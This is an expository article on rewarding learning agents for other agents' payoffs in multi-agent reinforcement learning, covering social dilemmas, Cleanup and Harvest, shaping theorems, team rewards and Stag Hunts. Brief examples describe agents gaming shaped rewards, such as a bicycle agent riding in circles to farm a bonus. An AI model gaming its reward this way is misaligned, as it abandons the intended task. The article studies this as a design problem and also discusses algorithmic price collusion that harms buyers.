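# Rewarding agents for other agents' payoffs in multi-agent reinforcement learning

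## Social dilemmas, learning agents and two kinds of reward

Multi-agent reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which several agents learn at once in a shared environment. An agent is a program that chooses actions, receives a numerical reward, and learns by trial and error to favour the actions that bring more reward. In the simplest setup, each agent learns only from its own reward. Researchers have also trained agents on rewards that include other agents' payoffs, so that an agent gains when the others do well, or loses when it gets too far ahead of them. The idea is older than deep learning, but since 2017 researchers have applied it to agents built on deep neural networks, in games with many steps. They have tried this mostly in social dilemmas, where each party does best by acting selfishly, but all end up worse off when everyone does so.

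### The Prisoner's Dilemma and its relatives

In the Prisoner's Dilemma, the best-known social dilemma, two players each choose once whether to cooperate or defect, without knowing what the other will do. If both cooperate, they get 3 points each, and if both defect, they get 1 each. If only one defects, the defector gets 5 and the cooperator gets 0. A player therefore scores more by defecting whatever the other does (5 instead of 3 against a cooperator, 1 instead of 0 against a defector). This makes mutual defection the game's only Nash equilibrium, meaning a set of strategies from which no player gains by changing its own alone.

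Selfish learners reach mutual defection without any reasoning about equilibria. Suppose the other player cooperates with probability p. Cooperation then earns 3p on average, and defection earns 5p + (1 − p), or 4p + 1. Defection therefore earns p + 1 more, whatever p is. An agent that keeps a running estimate of each action's payoff will eventually estimate that defection earns more and choose it more often. The other agent learns the same way, so p falls, and the pair settles at 1 point each, although both would earn 3 by cooperating.

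Leibo, Zambaldi and colleagues (2017) give the general condition in *Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning in Sequential Social Dilemmas*. The payoffs are usually written R for mutual cooperation (3 above), P for mutual defection (1), T for the temptation to defect on a cooperator (5), and S for the "sucker" who cooperates with a defector (0). A game is a social dilemma when R > P, R > S and 2R > T + S, and either T > R or P > S, or both, hold. The third inequality means that players earn more by always cooperating than by taking turns exploiting each other. T > R is called greed, because a player gains by defecting on a cooperator, and P > S is called fear, because a player who cooperates with a defector earns less than if both defected. The Prisoner's Dilemma has both, Chicken has only greed, and the Stag Hunt has only fear, so a player in the Stag Hunt would cooperate if it could count on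 the other to do so.

### Dilemmas played over many steps

A single choice between two actions leaves out much of what makes real dilemmas hard. To preserve a village's fish stock, for example, each crew has to limit its catch day after day, and has to learn how. Leibo and colleagues therefore treat cooperation as a property of policies, not of single actions. A policy is a rule that takes what an agent observes and returns a probability for each available action.

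The setting for such policies is a Markov game. The environment is in some state, of which each agent may see only a part. All agents act at the same time, the state changes in a way that depends on all their actions and usually on chance, and each agent i receives its own reward r_i. Then the next step begins. An agent tries to maximise its expected discounted return, the sum of its rewards with each later one shrunk by a factor gamma per step:

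r_i(0) + gamma × r_i(1) + gamma² × r_i(2) + …

Leibo and colleagues set gamma to 0.99 by default in their experiments, so a reward 100 steps away counts a little over a third as much as the same reward now.

Most agents in this literature are independent learners, meaning that each learns from its own experience and treats the others as part of its environment. This approach is simple and needs no central controller, but each agent's environment keeps changing because the other agents are learning too. *A Review of Cooperation in Multi-agent Learning* (Du, Leibo and colleagues, 2023) calls this problem non-stationarity. Independent learners also do not reason about how their own behavior will change what the others learn.

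Leibo and colleagues test whether a Markov game is a social dilemma by reducing it to a small payoff table. They play cooperative and defecting policies against each other and use the average returns as R, P, S and T. If these four numbers satisfy the inequalities, the game is a sequential social dilemma. In Gathering, one of their examples, two agents collect apples and can temporarily remove each other from play with a beam. They used policies trained where apples were plentiful, which rarely fired, as the cooperators, and policies trained under scarcity, which fired often, as the defectors. The resulting table was a Prisoner's Dilemma. The result depends on where the researcher draws the line between cooperative and defecting policies, since aggression comes in degrees.

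Larger groups need another representation, because a payoff table for five players has five dimensions. Hughes, Leibo and colleagues (2018), in *Inequity aversion improves cooperation in intertemporal social dilemmas*, extended the definition to N players by counting cooperators. Let C(m) be the average return of a cooperator, and D(m) that of a defector, when m of the *other* players cooperate. The game is a sequential social dilemma if

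- C(N − 1) > D(0), so that everyone does better when all cooperate than when all defect;
- C(N − 1) > C(0), so that a cooperator does better in company than alone among defectors;
- D(m) > C(m) either when m is small (fear) or when m is large (greed), or in both cases.

A Schelling diagram, named after the economist Thomas Schelling, plots these two curves against m, the number of cooperating co-players. Where the defection curve is higher, a player gains by defecting and the number of cooperators tends to fall; where the cooperation curve is higher, the number tends to rise. With two players, each curve has only two points, so the three classic games fit in a table. The Chicken and Stag Hunt payoffs are those of Leibo and colleagues.

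| Game | C(0) | D(0) | C(1) | D(1) | Equilibria without randomising |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's Dilemma | 0 | 1 | 3 | 5 | both defect |
| Chicken | 1 | 0 | 3 | 4 | one cooperates, the other defects |
| Stag Hunt | 0 | 1 | 4 | 3 | both cooperate, or both defect |

In the Prisoner's Dilemma, the defection curve lies above the cooperation curve along its whole length, so an agent gets a higher payoff by defecting, whatever the others do. But each agent gets more when everyone cooperates (3, the right-hand end of the cooperation curve) than when everyone defects (1, the left-hand end of the defection curve). In the Stag Hunt, the curves cross, and whether a learner cooperates or defects depends on which side of the crossing the group starts from.

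Some sequential dilemmas are also *intertemporal*. Hughes and colleagues use the word for games in which defecting earns an agent the most over the next few steps, whatever the others do, but harms the group later. Besides finding a way to cooperate with the others, a learner in such a game has to connect a loss with something it did hundreds of steps earlier, which trial-and-error learning does slowly and unreliably.

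### Cleanup and Harvest

Two intertemporal dilemmas recur throughout the experiments on other-regarding agents. Both are grid games seen from above. In the versions of Hughes and colleagues, five agents play, and each sees a square of 15 by 15 cells around itself. An agent gets +1 for each apple it eats. Every agent can also fire a fining beam, which deducts 1 point from the user and 50 from the target if it hits, and nothing if it misses. There are no other extrinsic rewards.

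Cleanup is a public goods dilemma, in which somebody has to give something up to provide what everyone shares. Apples grow in an orchard fed by a river some way off. Waste enters the river with probability 0.5 at each step until it covers 40 per cent of the water. Apples grow more slowly as waste builds up, and above a threshold they stop growing. An episode starts with the river just past that threshold, so nobody eats until somebody has cleaned. Agents clean with a second beam, which gives them no reward, and while they are at the river the others can eat in the orchard.

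Harvest is a commons dilemma, in which agents are tempted to take too much. Whether an apple grows back on an empty spot depends on how many uneaten apples lie within two horizontal or vertical steps of it. The probability per step is 0.05 with three or more neighbours, 0.02 with two, 0.005 with one and zero with none. A spot with three neighbours therefore refills after about 20 steps on average and a spot with one after about 200, while a patch that agents have stripped bare stays bare until the episode ends at step 1,000. Agents cooperate by leaving apples uneaten, but others may then eat those apples.

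*A multi-agent reinforcement learning model of common-pool resource appropriation* (Perolat, Beattie and colleagues, 2017) introduced the game as the commons game. Hughes and colleagues called it Harvest, and it is now usually called Commons Harvest. In the original version, the beam removed its target from play for 25 steps instead of fining it. *SocialJax* (2025), a suite of such environments, has three variants of Commons Harvest, one with an open field and two in which the apples grow inside rooms that agents might defend.

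Hughes and colleagues checked that both games are social dilemmas by measuring their Schelling diagrams. They could not pick out cooperative policies directly, so they altered the environment instead. In Harvest, they stopped some agents from gathering apples where they were sparse. In Cleanup, they removed some agents' ability to clean and gave the rest a small group reward to encourage cooperation. The resulting curves satisfy the definition of a social dilemma if cooperation and defection are understood in terms of these changes.

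### How selfish learners fare

Perolat and colleagues trained a group of selfish learners in the original commons game. At first the agents moved at random, ate the apples they bumped into, and left plenty behind. As they got better at finding apples, the group's harvest collapsed. It reached its low point after roughly 1,500 episodes of training, when the agents collected less than half as many apples as when they had acted at random, and the orchard was dead about halfway through each episode. A single agent alone on a small map learned to harvest sustainably, since any apples it left were still there for it later. The agents were therefore capable of restraint, but the presence of other agents undermined it.

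The group later recovered and even slightly surpassed its starting level. Agents had learned to knock each other out of play rather than to show restraint, so fewer of them were harvesting at any moment. When Perolat and colleagues disabled the beam, the learned policies were much less sustainable. A beam that fines its targets leaves them in play, so it does not reduce the number of agents harvesting. In the later versions of Harvest and in Cleanup, Hughes and colleagues found that selfish agents trained with A3C, a standard deep reinforcement learning algorithm, failed to reach a good outcome for the group.

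Mohamed, Kotamreddy and Jose (2026), in *Self-Referenced Social Preferences*, start from that result, taking it as known that independent deep learners fail to cooperate in both games. *Integrated Altruistic and Fairness Preference Induces Advanced Mutual Cooperation* (2026) reports that selfish agents came last of all the methods compared in a two-agent Cleanup, averaged over ten training runs.

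Language models have the same problem, even though nobody trains them on the game's rewards. In *OpenSocialJax*, Guo, Fang and colleagues (2026) put eight recent models into extended versions of the two games with hidden rules, in teams of five copies of the same model. Every team eventually exhausted the orchard in the Harvest version. In mixed teams, one cooperative agent could keep the river clean for everybody, though this lowered its own return. No single agent could save the orchard, because under the game's rules its restraint does not stop the other four from eating.

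### Measuring how a group does

Return fully measures a single agent's performance, but Perolat and colleagues argued that no single number can do this for several agents. They proposed a set of measures that later papers have largely kept. Here, R_i denotes the total of agent i's extrinsic rewards over an episode.

Collective return is the sum of all the R_i. Some papers divide it by the number of agents and some by the number of steps, so figures from different papers are seldom directly comparable.

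Equality is one minus the Gini coefficient, the usual measure of income inequality:

E = 1 − (sum of |R_i − R_j| over all ordered pairs of agents) / (2N × sum of all R_i)

It equals 1 when all agents earn the same and falls to 1/N if one agent takes everything, which for five agents is 0.2. The formula requires non-negative returns. Heavy fining can push the total in the denominator towards zero, making the fraction meaningless.

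Sustainability is the average time step at which agents receive positive rewards, so it measures when they eat apples rather than how many they eat. A group that eats all the apples at an even pace in the first 200 steps scores about 100, and one that eats steadily for all 1,000 steps scores about 500.

Collective return needs to be read alongside other measures because it can be higher even when one agent gets nothing. Suppose five agents play Cleanup. If they take turns cleaning the river and each eats 60 apples, the collective return is 300 and equality is 1. If one agent cleans for the whole episode and eats nothing while the other four eat 100 apples each, the collective return is 400, a third higher, and equality falls only to 0.8. In general, when one of N agents gets nothing and the rest earn the same, the Gini coefficient is 1/N, so the larger the group, the less this inequality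 raises the coefficient.

Mohamed and colleagues found that their most productive configurations often left one agent with almost nothing, so they also report the return of the worst-off agent. Du and colleagues connect this measure with the philosopher John Rawls, and note that researchers have little agreement on how to measure cooperation beyond the agents' total return.

### Extrinsic, intrinsic and other-regarding reward

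All of these measures use the payoffs that come from the environment itself (the apples and the fines). An agent's payoff from the environment, r_i, is its *extrinsic* reward. A designer can also train the agent on additional reward, which is called *intrinsic* whether the designer supplies it or the agent computes it. The agent learns to maximise the sum of the two, the training reward u_i. The distinction matters for reading results, because researchers train agents on u_i but judge the group on r_i, and an agent can collect a lot of intrinsic reward while the group earns little extrinsic reward.

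An *other-regarding* reward is an intrinsic reward computed from the extrinsic rewards of other agents. A simple form gives the agent a weighted average of its own payoff and theirs:

u_i = (1 − k) r_i + k × (mean of r_j over the other agents)

The number k is the weight on the others' mean payoff. At k = 0 the agent is selfish, at k = 0.5 it weights its own payoff and the others' mean equally, and at k = 1 it counts only theirs. A large enough k makes cooperation the better choice even in the Prisoner's Dilemma. The right-hand side can also be written as r_i plus k times the difference between the others' mean and r_i, which separates the extrinsic part from the intrinsic part. Other designs penalise differences between an agent's payoff and the others' payoffs instead of rewarding the others' gains.

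Papers use the term "intrinsic motivation" differently. Du and colleagues reserve it for reward shaping that uses only the extrinsic rewards of other agents, reasoning that an agent shaped this way has social motives beyond its own payoff. In psychology, where the term originated, it covers whatever people do because they enjoy it, such as play and exploration. In single-agent reinforcement learning, it often means curiosity, a bonus for reaching situations the agent has not met before, which involves no other agents. Some social bonuses are also not other-regarding in the strict sense, since an agent can earn one for influencing what others do, regardless of how they fare as a result.

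An early socially aware reward is close to that boundary. In *Emerging Social Awareness* (2011), Sequeira, Melo and colleagues placed two independent learners in a small foraging world, where an agent gained 1 point for being full and lost 0.15 for being hungry. They added social signals to this reward. An agent that had been the last to eat received a bonus for leaving the next food alone and a penalty for taking it. A search then found the mix of signals that gave the pair the highest combined extrinsic reward.

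In the harshest scenario there was one source of food, and whichever agent had just eaten restarted closer to it, so a selfish agent could keep eating while the other starved. Over 100,000 steps, averaged across 100 runs, a pair trained on extrinsic reward alone totalled −4,029.9, while a pair trained with the social signals totalled 2,355.8. When there were two sources of food and no need to share, the signals made little difference (13,969.9 against 13,629.1). Sequeira and colleagues tuned the mix separately for each scenario, so the figures show only what a well-chosen social reward can do there. Their signals depended on which agent had eaten last, not on how much reward the other agent had received, so they are closely related to other-regarding rewards but are not an example of them.

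## How this differs from ordinary reward shaping and from a team reward

Reward shaping is the old practice of adding reward to what the environment gives, usually to speed up learning. An agent rewarded only at a distant goal may wander for a long time before reaching it even once, so the designer also rewards it a little for progress along the way. The designer still wants the agent to end up behaving as it would have without the extra reward. In a social dilemma, the designer wants to change how selfish agents end up behaving, so an other-regarding reward has to alter the final behavior that a good shaping reward must leave unchanged.

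### Shaping that leaves the best policy alone

A badly designed bonus can teach an agent to collect the bonus instead of completing the task. In 1998, Randløv and Alstrøm rewarded an agent for riding a simulated bicycle towards a goal but did not penalise it for riding away, and it learned to ride in circles around the starting point. Klassen's 2016 lecture slides, *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, illustrate the problem with a row of positions leading to a goal. The agent loses 1 point for each move and gains 100 for reaching the goal. If the designer adds 3 points for every move towards the goal, a step forward gains 2 points and a step back loses 1. The agent then gains a point each time it goes forward and back, so without discounting it can earn more by repeating this forever than by reaching the goal.

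Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, found a form of bonus that avoids this. The designer gives every state s a number Phi(s), called its potential, which might be a rough estimate of how close the state is to the goal. For each move from a state s to a state s′, the agent then receives the extra reward

F(s, s′) = gamma × Phi(s′) − Phi(s)

where gamma is the discount factor the agent already uses. In Klassen's example, the potentials along the row are 0, 3, 6 and 9. A move forward still earns 3 extra points, but a move back now costs 3 extra, so going forward and back loses 2 points in total, exactly as it did before the designer added anything. The theorem of Ng and colleagues is that this always works: every policy that is optimal with F added is also optimal without it, and vice versa.

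The quickest proof is to add up the bonuses. If the agent passes through states s0, s1, s2 and so on, their discounted sum is

[gamma × Phi(s1) − Phi(s0)] + gamma × [gamma × Phi(s2) − Phi(s1)] + gamma² × [gamma × Phi(s3) − Phi(s2)] + … = −Phi(s0)

Every potential after the first appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, so these cancel. Only the potential of the starting state remains, and the agent's actions can't affect it. Shaping therefore lowers the return of every policy by the same amount and leaves their ranking unchanged.

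If an episode stops after N steps, a second term remains, gamma^N × Phi(sN), and the agent can influence it by choosing where to finish. *Potential-Based Reward Shaping For Intrinsic Motivation* (Forbes, Gupta and colleagues, 2024) describes an earlier fix, which was to set the potential to zero at the final step.

Ng and colleagues also proved the converse, that any added reward without this form changes the optimal policy in at least one environment, though it may be harmless in a given one. A designer who doesn't know the environment therefore has to use this form to guarantee that the optimal policy stays the same.

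### Several agents, the same equilibria

A game with several learners has no single optimal policy to preserve, because each agent's best policy depends on what the others do. Devlin and Kudenko (2011), in *Theoretical Considerations of Potential-Based Reward Shaping for Multi-Agent Systems*, extended the theorem to Nash equilibria. They hold the policies of all agents but one fixed. The remaining agent's potentials then cancel as before, and its return shifts by the same constant whichever policy it follows. Shaping therefore doesn't change its best replies to the others. This is true of every agent, so the game's equilibria also stay the same, however many agents receive the extra reward.

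Shaping can still change which of those equilibria the agents reach. Devlin and Kudenko proved that a shaped agent learns just like an unshaped agent whose initial estimate for each state is raised by that state's potential. These initial estimates affect what the agent tries first, which in turn changes what the other agents experience.

Devlin and Kudenko demonstrated this in a small game for two agents. The first agent chooses between a safe branch, worth 9 points, and a risky branch in which both agents pick one of two actions. They get 10 points if they pick the same action and lose 10 if they differ. Taking the safe branch is an equilibrium, and so is matching on either action. They trained pairs of agents for 100,000 episodes and repeated each condition 100 times. Unshaped agents ended up matching 72 per cent of the time. The figure was 100 per cent with potentials that rose towards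 a match and 0 per cent with potentials that rose towards a mismatch. Agents in this last condition settled on the safe branch instead of learning to mismatch, because a mismatch is not an equilibrium and no potential can make it one.

In a further condition, Devlin and Kudenko dropped the potential form and rewarded agents for entering certain states, with 30 points for the state that follows a mismatch. This bonus outweighed the loss of 10, and the agents learned to mismatch. Devlin and Kudenko saw this as a warning, because they wanted to help agents with a task whose rewards were already right. Other-regarding rewards, by contrast, are designed to alter equilibria.

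### The Prisoner's Dilemma with a weight on the other player

With two agents, the weighted average from the previous section is u_i = (1 − k) r_i + k r_j, which adds k × (r_j − r_i) to the extrinsic reward. Over an episode, these additions sum to k times the gap between the two agents' returns, which depends on both agents' actions. The added terms do not cancel as they do in potential-based shaping, so the theorems about potential-based shaping do not apply.

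In the Prisoner's Dilemma with payoffs 5, 3, 1 and 0, an agent with weight k faces these training rewards:

| | Other cooperates | Other defects |
|---|---|---|
| Agent cooperates | 3 | 5k |
| Agent defects | 5 − 5k | 1 |

The entries for equal outcomes stay at 3 and 1 because the average of two equal payoffs is that same payoff. For unequal outcomes, a larger k raises the agent's reward when it is exploited and lowers its reward when it exploits the other agent.

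Suppose again that the other agent cooperates with probability p. For a selfish agent, defection earned p + 1 more than cooperation. With the weight k, the advantage of cooperating over defecting is

5k − (1 + p)

and the agent's best reply depends on whether this is positive. Since p lies between 0 and 1, there are two thresholds:

- Below k = 0.2, the expression is negative for every p. Defection dominates, and two such agents defect just as selfish ones do.
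- Between 0.2 and 0.4, the expression is positive when p is small and negative when p is large. The best reply to a defector is to cooperate, and the best reply to a cooperator is to defect.
- Above 0.4, the expression is positive for every p, so cooperation dominates.

In the middle range, the Prisoner's Dilemma becomes a game of Chicken. At k = 0.3, for example, an agent facing a defector gets 1.5 for cooperating and 1 for defecting, while an agent facing a cooperator gets 3 for cooperating and 3.5 for defecting. If neither agent randomises, the only equilibria are the two in which one cooperates and the other defects. Together the agents then collect 5 extrinsic points instead of the 2 they would get from mutual defection, but the defector collects all 5. In a third equilibrium, each agent cooperates with probability 5k − 1, which is one half here. A moderate amount of concern for the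 other agent therefore raises the group's return but divides it unequally, and only a larger amount leads to mutual cooperation.

The thresholds come from the two temptations to defect in the original game, greed and fear, each measured relative to the gap between the best and worst payoffs. An agent prefers to cooperate with a cooperator once k exceeds the greed threshold, (T − R)/(T − S), and with a defector once k exceeds the fear threshold, (P − S)/(T − S). With the usual payoffs, these are 0.4 and 0.2. In a Prisoner's Dilemma with payoffs 4, 3, 2 and −1, they are 0.2 and 0.6, so overcoming fear requires a larger k than overcoming greed. When k is between 0.2 and 0.6, this second game becomes a Stag Hunt, and mutual defection remains an equilibrium alongside mutual cooperation.

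This qualifies an example in Garrido-Merchán (2026), *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?*, a monograph on the links between game theory and reinforcement learning. Garrido-Merchán writes that if each player in the Prisoner's Dilemma receives the sum of both rewards, mutual cooperation becomes the only equilibrium. Receiving the sum gives the same incentives as k = 0.5, since doubling all of an agent's rewards does not affect its choices. The result is correct for the payoffs 5, 3, 1 and 0, but with 4, 3, 2 and −1 the agents could still get stuck in mutual defection. Garrido-Merchán's main point holds for both sets of payoffs. Summing the rewards may be the right engineering decision, but researchers should report it as a change to the problem, not as a faster way of solving it.

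All this assumes that both agents have the same k. If an agent with k = 0.5 is paired with a selfish one, the first cooperates and the second defects, so the first earns 0 and the second 5. More training will not help the first agent, because its training reward is 2.5 when it cooperates and would be only 1 if it defected. A selfish partner can exploit any agent with k above 0.2, because the agent's best reply to a constant defector is then to cooperate. Selfish agents can therefore exploit an agent with k = 0.3, even though two such agents do not reach mutual cooperation with each other.

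### Why preserving the optimal policy would defeat the purpose

Much recent work on intrinsic rewards tries to keep them from having effects like these. In single-agent learning, a curiosity bonus can distract the agent from its task. Forbes and colleagues cite an agent that was rewarded for reaching situations it could not predict and became "addicted" to a screen flashing random images. Designers often respond by shrinking the bonus until the trouble stops, but this also shrinks its benefit and comes with no guarantee. Forbes and colleagues instead convert the intrinsic reward into a potential-based one. The ordinary theorem does not cover this, since a curiosity bonus depends on the agent's whole history and changes as the agent learns, so they proved a more general condition. Under it, the leftover terms in the sum may depend on the agent's actions if these dependencies cancel. In two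 small test environments, MiniGrid DoorKey and Cliff Walking, the conversion kept the agent from settling on a suboptimal policy and could speed up training. A follow-up, *Potential-Based Intrinsic Motivation* (2024), describes the converted reward as one that an agent cannot "hack" once it has converged to an optimal policy.

Similar guarantees exist for groups. *Agent-Temporal Credit Assignment for Optimal Policy Preservation in Sparse Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2024) restates that the potential form is both sufficient and necessary for preserving Nash equilibria in general, and uses that form in a method for redistributing sparse rewards. *ARMS* (2026), a method that shapes rewards automatically, relies instead on preserving an agent's order of preference. In a deterministic environment, a new reward function that does this also preserves the agent's best replies, and therefore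 the equilibria.

An other-regarding reward fails that test whenever it helps, because it helps by changing how the agent ranks outcomes. A selfish player in the Prisoner's Dilemma defects because it ranks exploiting the other player first (5), then mutual cooperation (3), mutual defection (1) and being exploited (0). At k = 0.5, mutual cooperation comes first (3), exploiting and being exploited tie at 2.5, and mutual defection comes last (1).

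The conversion of Forbes and colleagues would undo this change. It leaves the intrinsic reward as it is at every step except the last, where it cancels whatever the agent has collected so that the total no longer matters. Applied to k × (r_j − r_i), it would reward an agent for the other's gains throughout the episode and subtract that reward at the end. An agent that learned to look far enough ahead would go back to its selfish best reply. In a single-step game, the conversion would remove the intrinsic reward entirely.

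The guarantee is valuable when the extrinsic reward already describes what the designer wants. In a social dilemma, each agent's extrinsic reward describes only what is good for that agent, while the designer wants a high return for the group. *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) warns that arbitrary shaping for individual agents may alter strategic incentives and encourage free-riding. Both happen in the example above, where the agent at k = 0.5 has new incentives and its selfish partner free-rides on them.

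Potential-based shaping can still help when a good equilibrium exists but learners tend to miss it, as prosocial agents do in the Stag Hunts discussed in the next section. Even the Prisoner's Dilemma has cooperative equilibria when the same players meet repeatedly, because each can make its cooperation depend on the other's. Devlin and Kudenko cite a 2008 experiment by Babes, de Cote and Littman on the Prisoner's Dilemma, in which a shaped agent led an unshaped one to a joint policy with a higher average reward. When the game is played only once, no choice of potentials can add a cooperative equilibrium.

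### Other ways of writing the weight

Weighted sums of this kind are older than deep reinforcement learning. In *Altruism, selfishness, and spite in traffic routing*, Chen and Kempe (2008) studied drivers who choose routes through a congested network and count, besides their own delay, some of the extra delay they cause to others. They proved that if every driver gives the others' delay a weight of at least b, the price of anarchy is at most 1/b. The price of anarchy is the total delay when no driver wants to change route, divided by the lowest possible total delay. With b = 0.5, the total delay is therefore at most twice the lowest possible.

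For a game with n agents and rewards in place of delays, the altruism formula is

u_i = (1 − b) r_i + (b/n) × (sum of r_j over all n agents)

The sum includes agent i's own reward, so b is larger than the weight k on the other agents' rewards. With two agents, the agent's own reward has weight (1 − b) + b/2 = 1 − b/2 and the other's has weight b/2, so k = b/2. The Prisoner's Dilemma thresholds of k = 0.2 and k = 0.4 therefore correspond to b = 0.4 and b = 0.8. With n agents, k = b × (n − 1)/n.

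A later version by Chen, de Keijzer and colleagues, *Robust Price of Anarchy for Atomic Games with Altruistic Players*, gives weight b to the social cost as a whole. If the social cost is the sum of the players' costs, two agents in the reward version each maximise r_i + b r_j. This makes k = b/(1 + b), so the threshold for mutual cooperation becomes b = 2/3. The same degree of concern for the other agent can therefore be written as 0.4, 0.8 or 0.67, depending on the formula.

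At b = 1, both versions give every agent the same objective, either the mean or the sum of the group's rewards. This corresponds to k = 0.5 for two agents and k = 0.8 for five. Beyond that point, an agent weights the others' payoffs more than its own.

### Why not give everyone the total?

If every agent received the group's total reward, there would be no dilemma. An agent cleaning the river in Cleanup would gain from each apple the others ate, and no agent could gain at the group's expense. Researchers call a setting with one shared reward a team game, and much of multi-agent reinforcement learning studies such games. But a shared reward is hard to learn from.

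One difficulty with a team reward is credit assignment, working out which actions led to a reward. Du and colleagues explain that if one agent does something useful while another does something unhelpful, a shared reward does not show which deserves the credit. The problem grows with the number of agents. Suppose the returns of five agents vary independently between episodes, each with a standard deviation of 10. The total then has a standard deviation of about 22, so an agent that learns from the total needs roughly five times as many episodes to detect an effect of a given size as it would if the effect appeared in its own return.

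A shared reward can also stop an agent from learning at all. Sunehag and co-authors described this "lazy agent" problem in their 2018 paper on value-decomposition networks. After one agent learns something useful, a second agent that still acts largely at random gets in its way and lowers the reward of both. Suppose the team earns 10 points when the second agent stands still and 8 when it experiments. The second agent learns to stand still, even if the two could eventually have earned 20. Unlike a free-rider, which is better off for leaving the work to others, a lazy agent loses as much as its teammates do.

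Methods for team games try to derive a signal for each agent from the shared reward. Sunehag and co-authors trained a separate value function for each agent, with the functions summing to the value of the team's joint action. Each agent can then choose its action using its own function. However, a sum cannot represent the payoffs of some games. Garrido-Merchán gives the example of two agents who receive 8 if both choose the first action, 0 if both choose the second, and −12 if they differ. Even with unlimited data, the best possible sum of two individual functions is wrong by 8 in all four cases.

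Another method, the difference reward, gives an agent the team's total minus what the total would have been if that agent had taken some default action. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, with the sum of both payoffs as the total and defection as the default, an agent gets 1 for cooperating with a cooperator (6 instead of 5), 3 for cooperating with a defector (5 instead of 2), and 0 for defecting. Cooperation therefore dominates, and the reward reflects only the contribution of the agent's own choice. However, calculating it requires knowing what the total would have been under the default action, which is easy in a table with four entries but hard in an environment such as an orchard. Difference rewards also need not add up to the team's total. In an example with three workers who together produce 14, Garrido-Merchán calculates difference rewards of 6, 6 and 3, which add up to 15 because gains that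 require several workers are counted more than once. The Shapley value, which averages an agent's contribution over all the orders in which the workers could have joined, gives about 5.67, 5.67 and 2.67. These do add up to 14, but calculating them requires the value of many more combinations of workers.

All of these schemes need access to every agent's reward, or at least to the total. This information is available when one laboratory trains all the agents in a simulator. But Du and colleagues point out that agents may have different, confidential reward functions, and then they must communicate to pursue even the average reward. Agents with different owners may have no reason to communicate.

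Du and colleagues also note that individual rewards are easier to learn from, but that games with individual rewards contain many poor equilibria. An intermediate k is a compromise, and a designer can also change k over time. OpenAI did this with OpenAI Five, which beat the world champions at the video game Dota 2 in 2019. Its five agents each controlled one hero on the same team. Each hero had its own reward for things such as kills and gold, and OpenAI mixed this with the mean reward of the five heroes, using a weight it called "team spirit". It raised the weight from 0 towards 1 during training, so that the heroes could first learn basic skills from a clear individual signal and later learn to make sacrifices for the team. Because the mean includes the hero's own reward, a team spirit of 1 corresponds to k = 0.8.

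The five heroes in OpenAI Five won or lost together, so they did not face a social dilemma. Any conflict between them came from the individual rewards that OpenAI had added to help them learn. OpenAI Five's success therefore shows that moving gradually from individual to shared reward can work at a large scale, but it is not evidence about agents whose interests differ. OpenAI also subtracted the opposing team's mean reward from each hero's own, so that the two teams could not find ways of playing that benefited both.

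### Cooperation at somebody else's expense

Cooperation between rivals is not always welcome. The players in the earlier Prisoner's Dilemma could be two sellers, for whom cooperating means charging a high price and defecting means charging a low one. With the same payoffs, two sellers with k above 0.4 will both charge the high price. Buyers then pay more, and an agreement between the sellers to do this would be illegal in most countries.

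Research treats coordination between sellers on prices both as collusion and as cooperation. In *Learning to Resolve Social Dilemmas*, Fatima, Jennings and Wooldridge (2024) list overfishing and pricing algorithms among real-world social dilemmas. They expect a better understanding of dilemmas to help with overfishing by promoting cooperation, and with pricing algorithms by addressing tacit collusion, which is also a form of cooperation. They note that Rapoport and Chammah, in an early book on the Prisoner's Dilemma, used the term "tacit collusion" for mutual cooperation in that game. *Do LLMs Take Care of Their Own?* (2026) tests whether language models cooperate, including in a game where two competing sellers set prices. Step-by-step reasoning leads both sellers down to a price level of 2, although both would prefer to stay at 5. The paper treats this as a cooperation problem, like the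 Prisoner's Dilemma and the Stag Hunt.

The objection is right that a high collective return can be a bad thing. The sum covers only the agents in the game, and the payoffs of anyone outside it do not enter into the training reward. But this is a choice about whom to include, and a designer can make it differently. Suppose the buyers, taken as one party, gain nothing when both prices are high, 6 when one seller is cheap, and 10 when both are. Counting the buyers, the two high prices now produce a total of 6, and the two low prices a total of 12. Let each seller give the weight k to the mean payoff of the other seller and the buyers:

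- Against a high-price rival, a seller gets 3 − 1.5k for a high price and 5 − 2k for a low one.
- Against a low-price rival, it gets 5.5k for a high price and 1 + 4.5k for a low one.

The low price is better in both cases for every k below 1. The same formula that made the sellers collude now gives them no reason to, because it also counts the payoffs of the buyers, who would pay the higher price. This problem does not arise in Cleanup and Harvest, because those games include no one outside the group of agents whom their cooperation could harm.

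## Prosocial agents in Stag Hunts

A Stag Hunt already has a mutually cooperative equilibrium, unlike a one-shot Prisoner's Dilemma, where an other-regarding reward has to create one. But agents that learn only from their own rewards often settle on a worse equilibrium. In *Prosocial learning agents solve generalized Stag Hunts better than selfish ones*, Peysakhovich and Lerer (2017) found that agents reach the better equilibrium more often when they are also rewarded for each other's payoffs, and that rewarding only one of the two agents this way can be enough.

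### Why learners drift to the safe choice

Two players each choose between hunting a stag and foraging for mushrooms. An agent's own payoff depends on both choices:

| | Partner hunts | Partner forages |
|---|---|---|
| Agent hunts | h | g |
| Agent forages | c | m |

The game is a *generalized Stag Hunt* if h > c ≥ m > g. In their experiments with this game, Peysakhovich and Lerer set h = 2 and c = m = 1, and varied g, the payoff of a hunter who hunts alone and gets gored. The examples below use g = −2.

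The game has two equilibria in which neither player randomises. If both hunt, each gets 2 and would get only 1 by switching to foraging. If both forage, each gets 1 and would get −2 by hunting alone. Mutual hunting is the *payoff-dominant* equilibrium, meaning that both players earn more there.

Suppose an agent believes that its partner will hunt with probability p. Hunting has the higher expected payoff when

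p × h + (1 − p) × g > p × c + (1 − p) × m

which is true when p is above the threshold

p* = (m − g) / (h − c + m − g)

With the example payoffs, hunting earns the agent 1 point more than foraging if the partner hunts (2 instead of 1) and 3 points less if the partner forages (−2 instead of 1). The threshold is therefore 3/(1 + 3) = 0.75. An agent that estimates a 70 per cent chance that its partner will hunt will forage. The partner observes this and lowers its own estimate, and soon both agents forage.

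The *basin of attraction* of an equilibrium is the set of starting points from which learning leads to it. If both agents start with beliefs above 0.75, they hunt, see each other hunting and grow more confident. If both start below 0.75, they end up foraging. If one starts above and the other below, the outcome depends on how each learns. The size of the basins depends on g, even though neither agent receives g at either equilibrium. At g = −20, for example, the threshold rises to 0.95.

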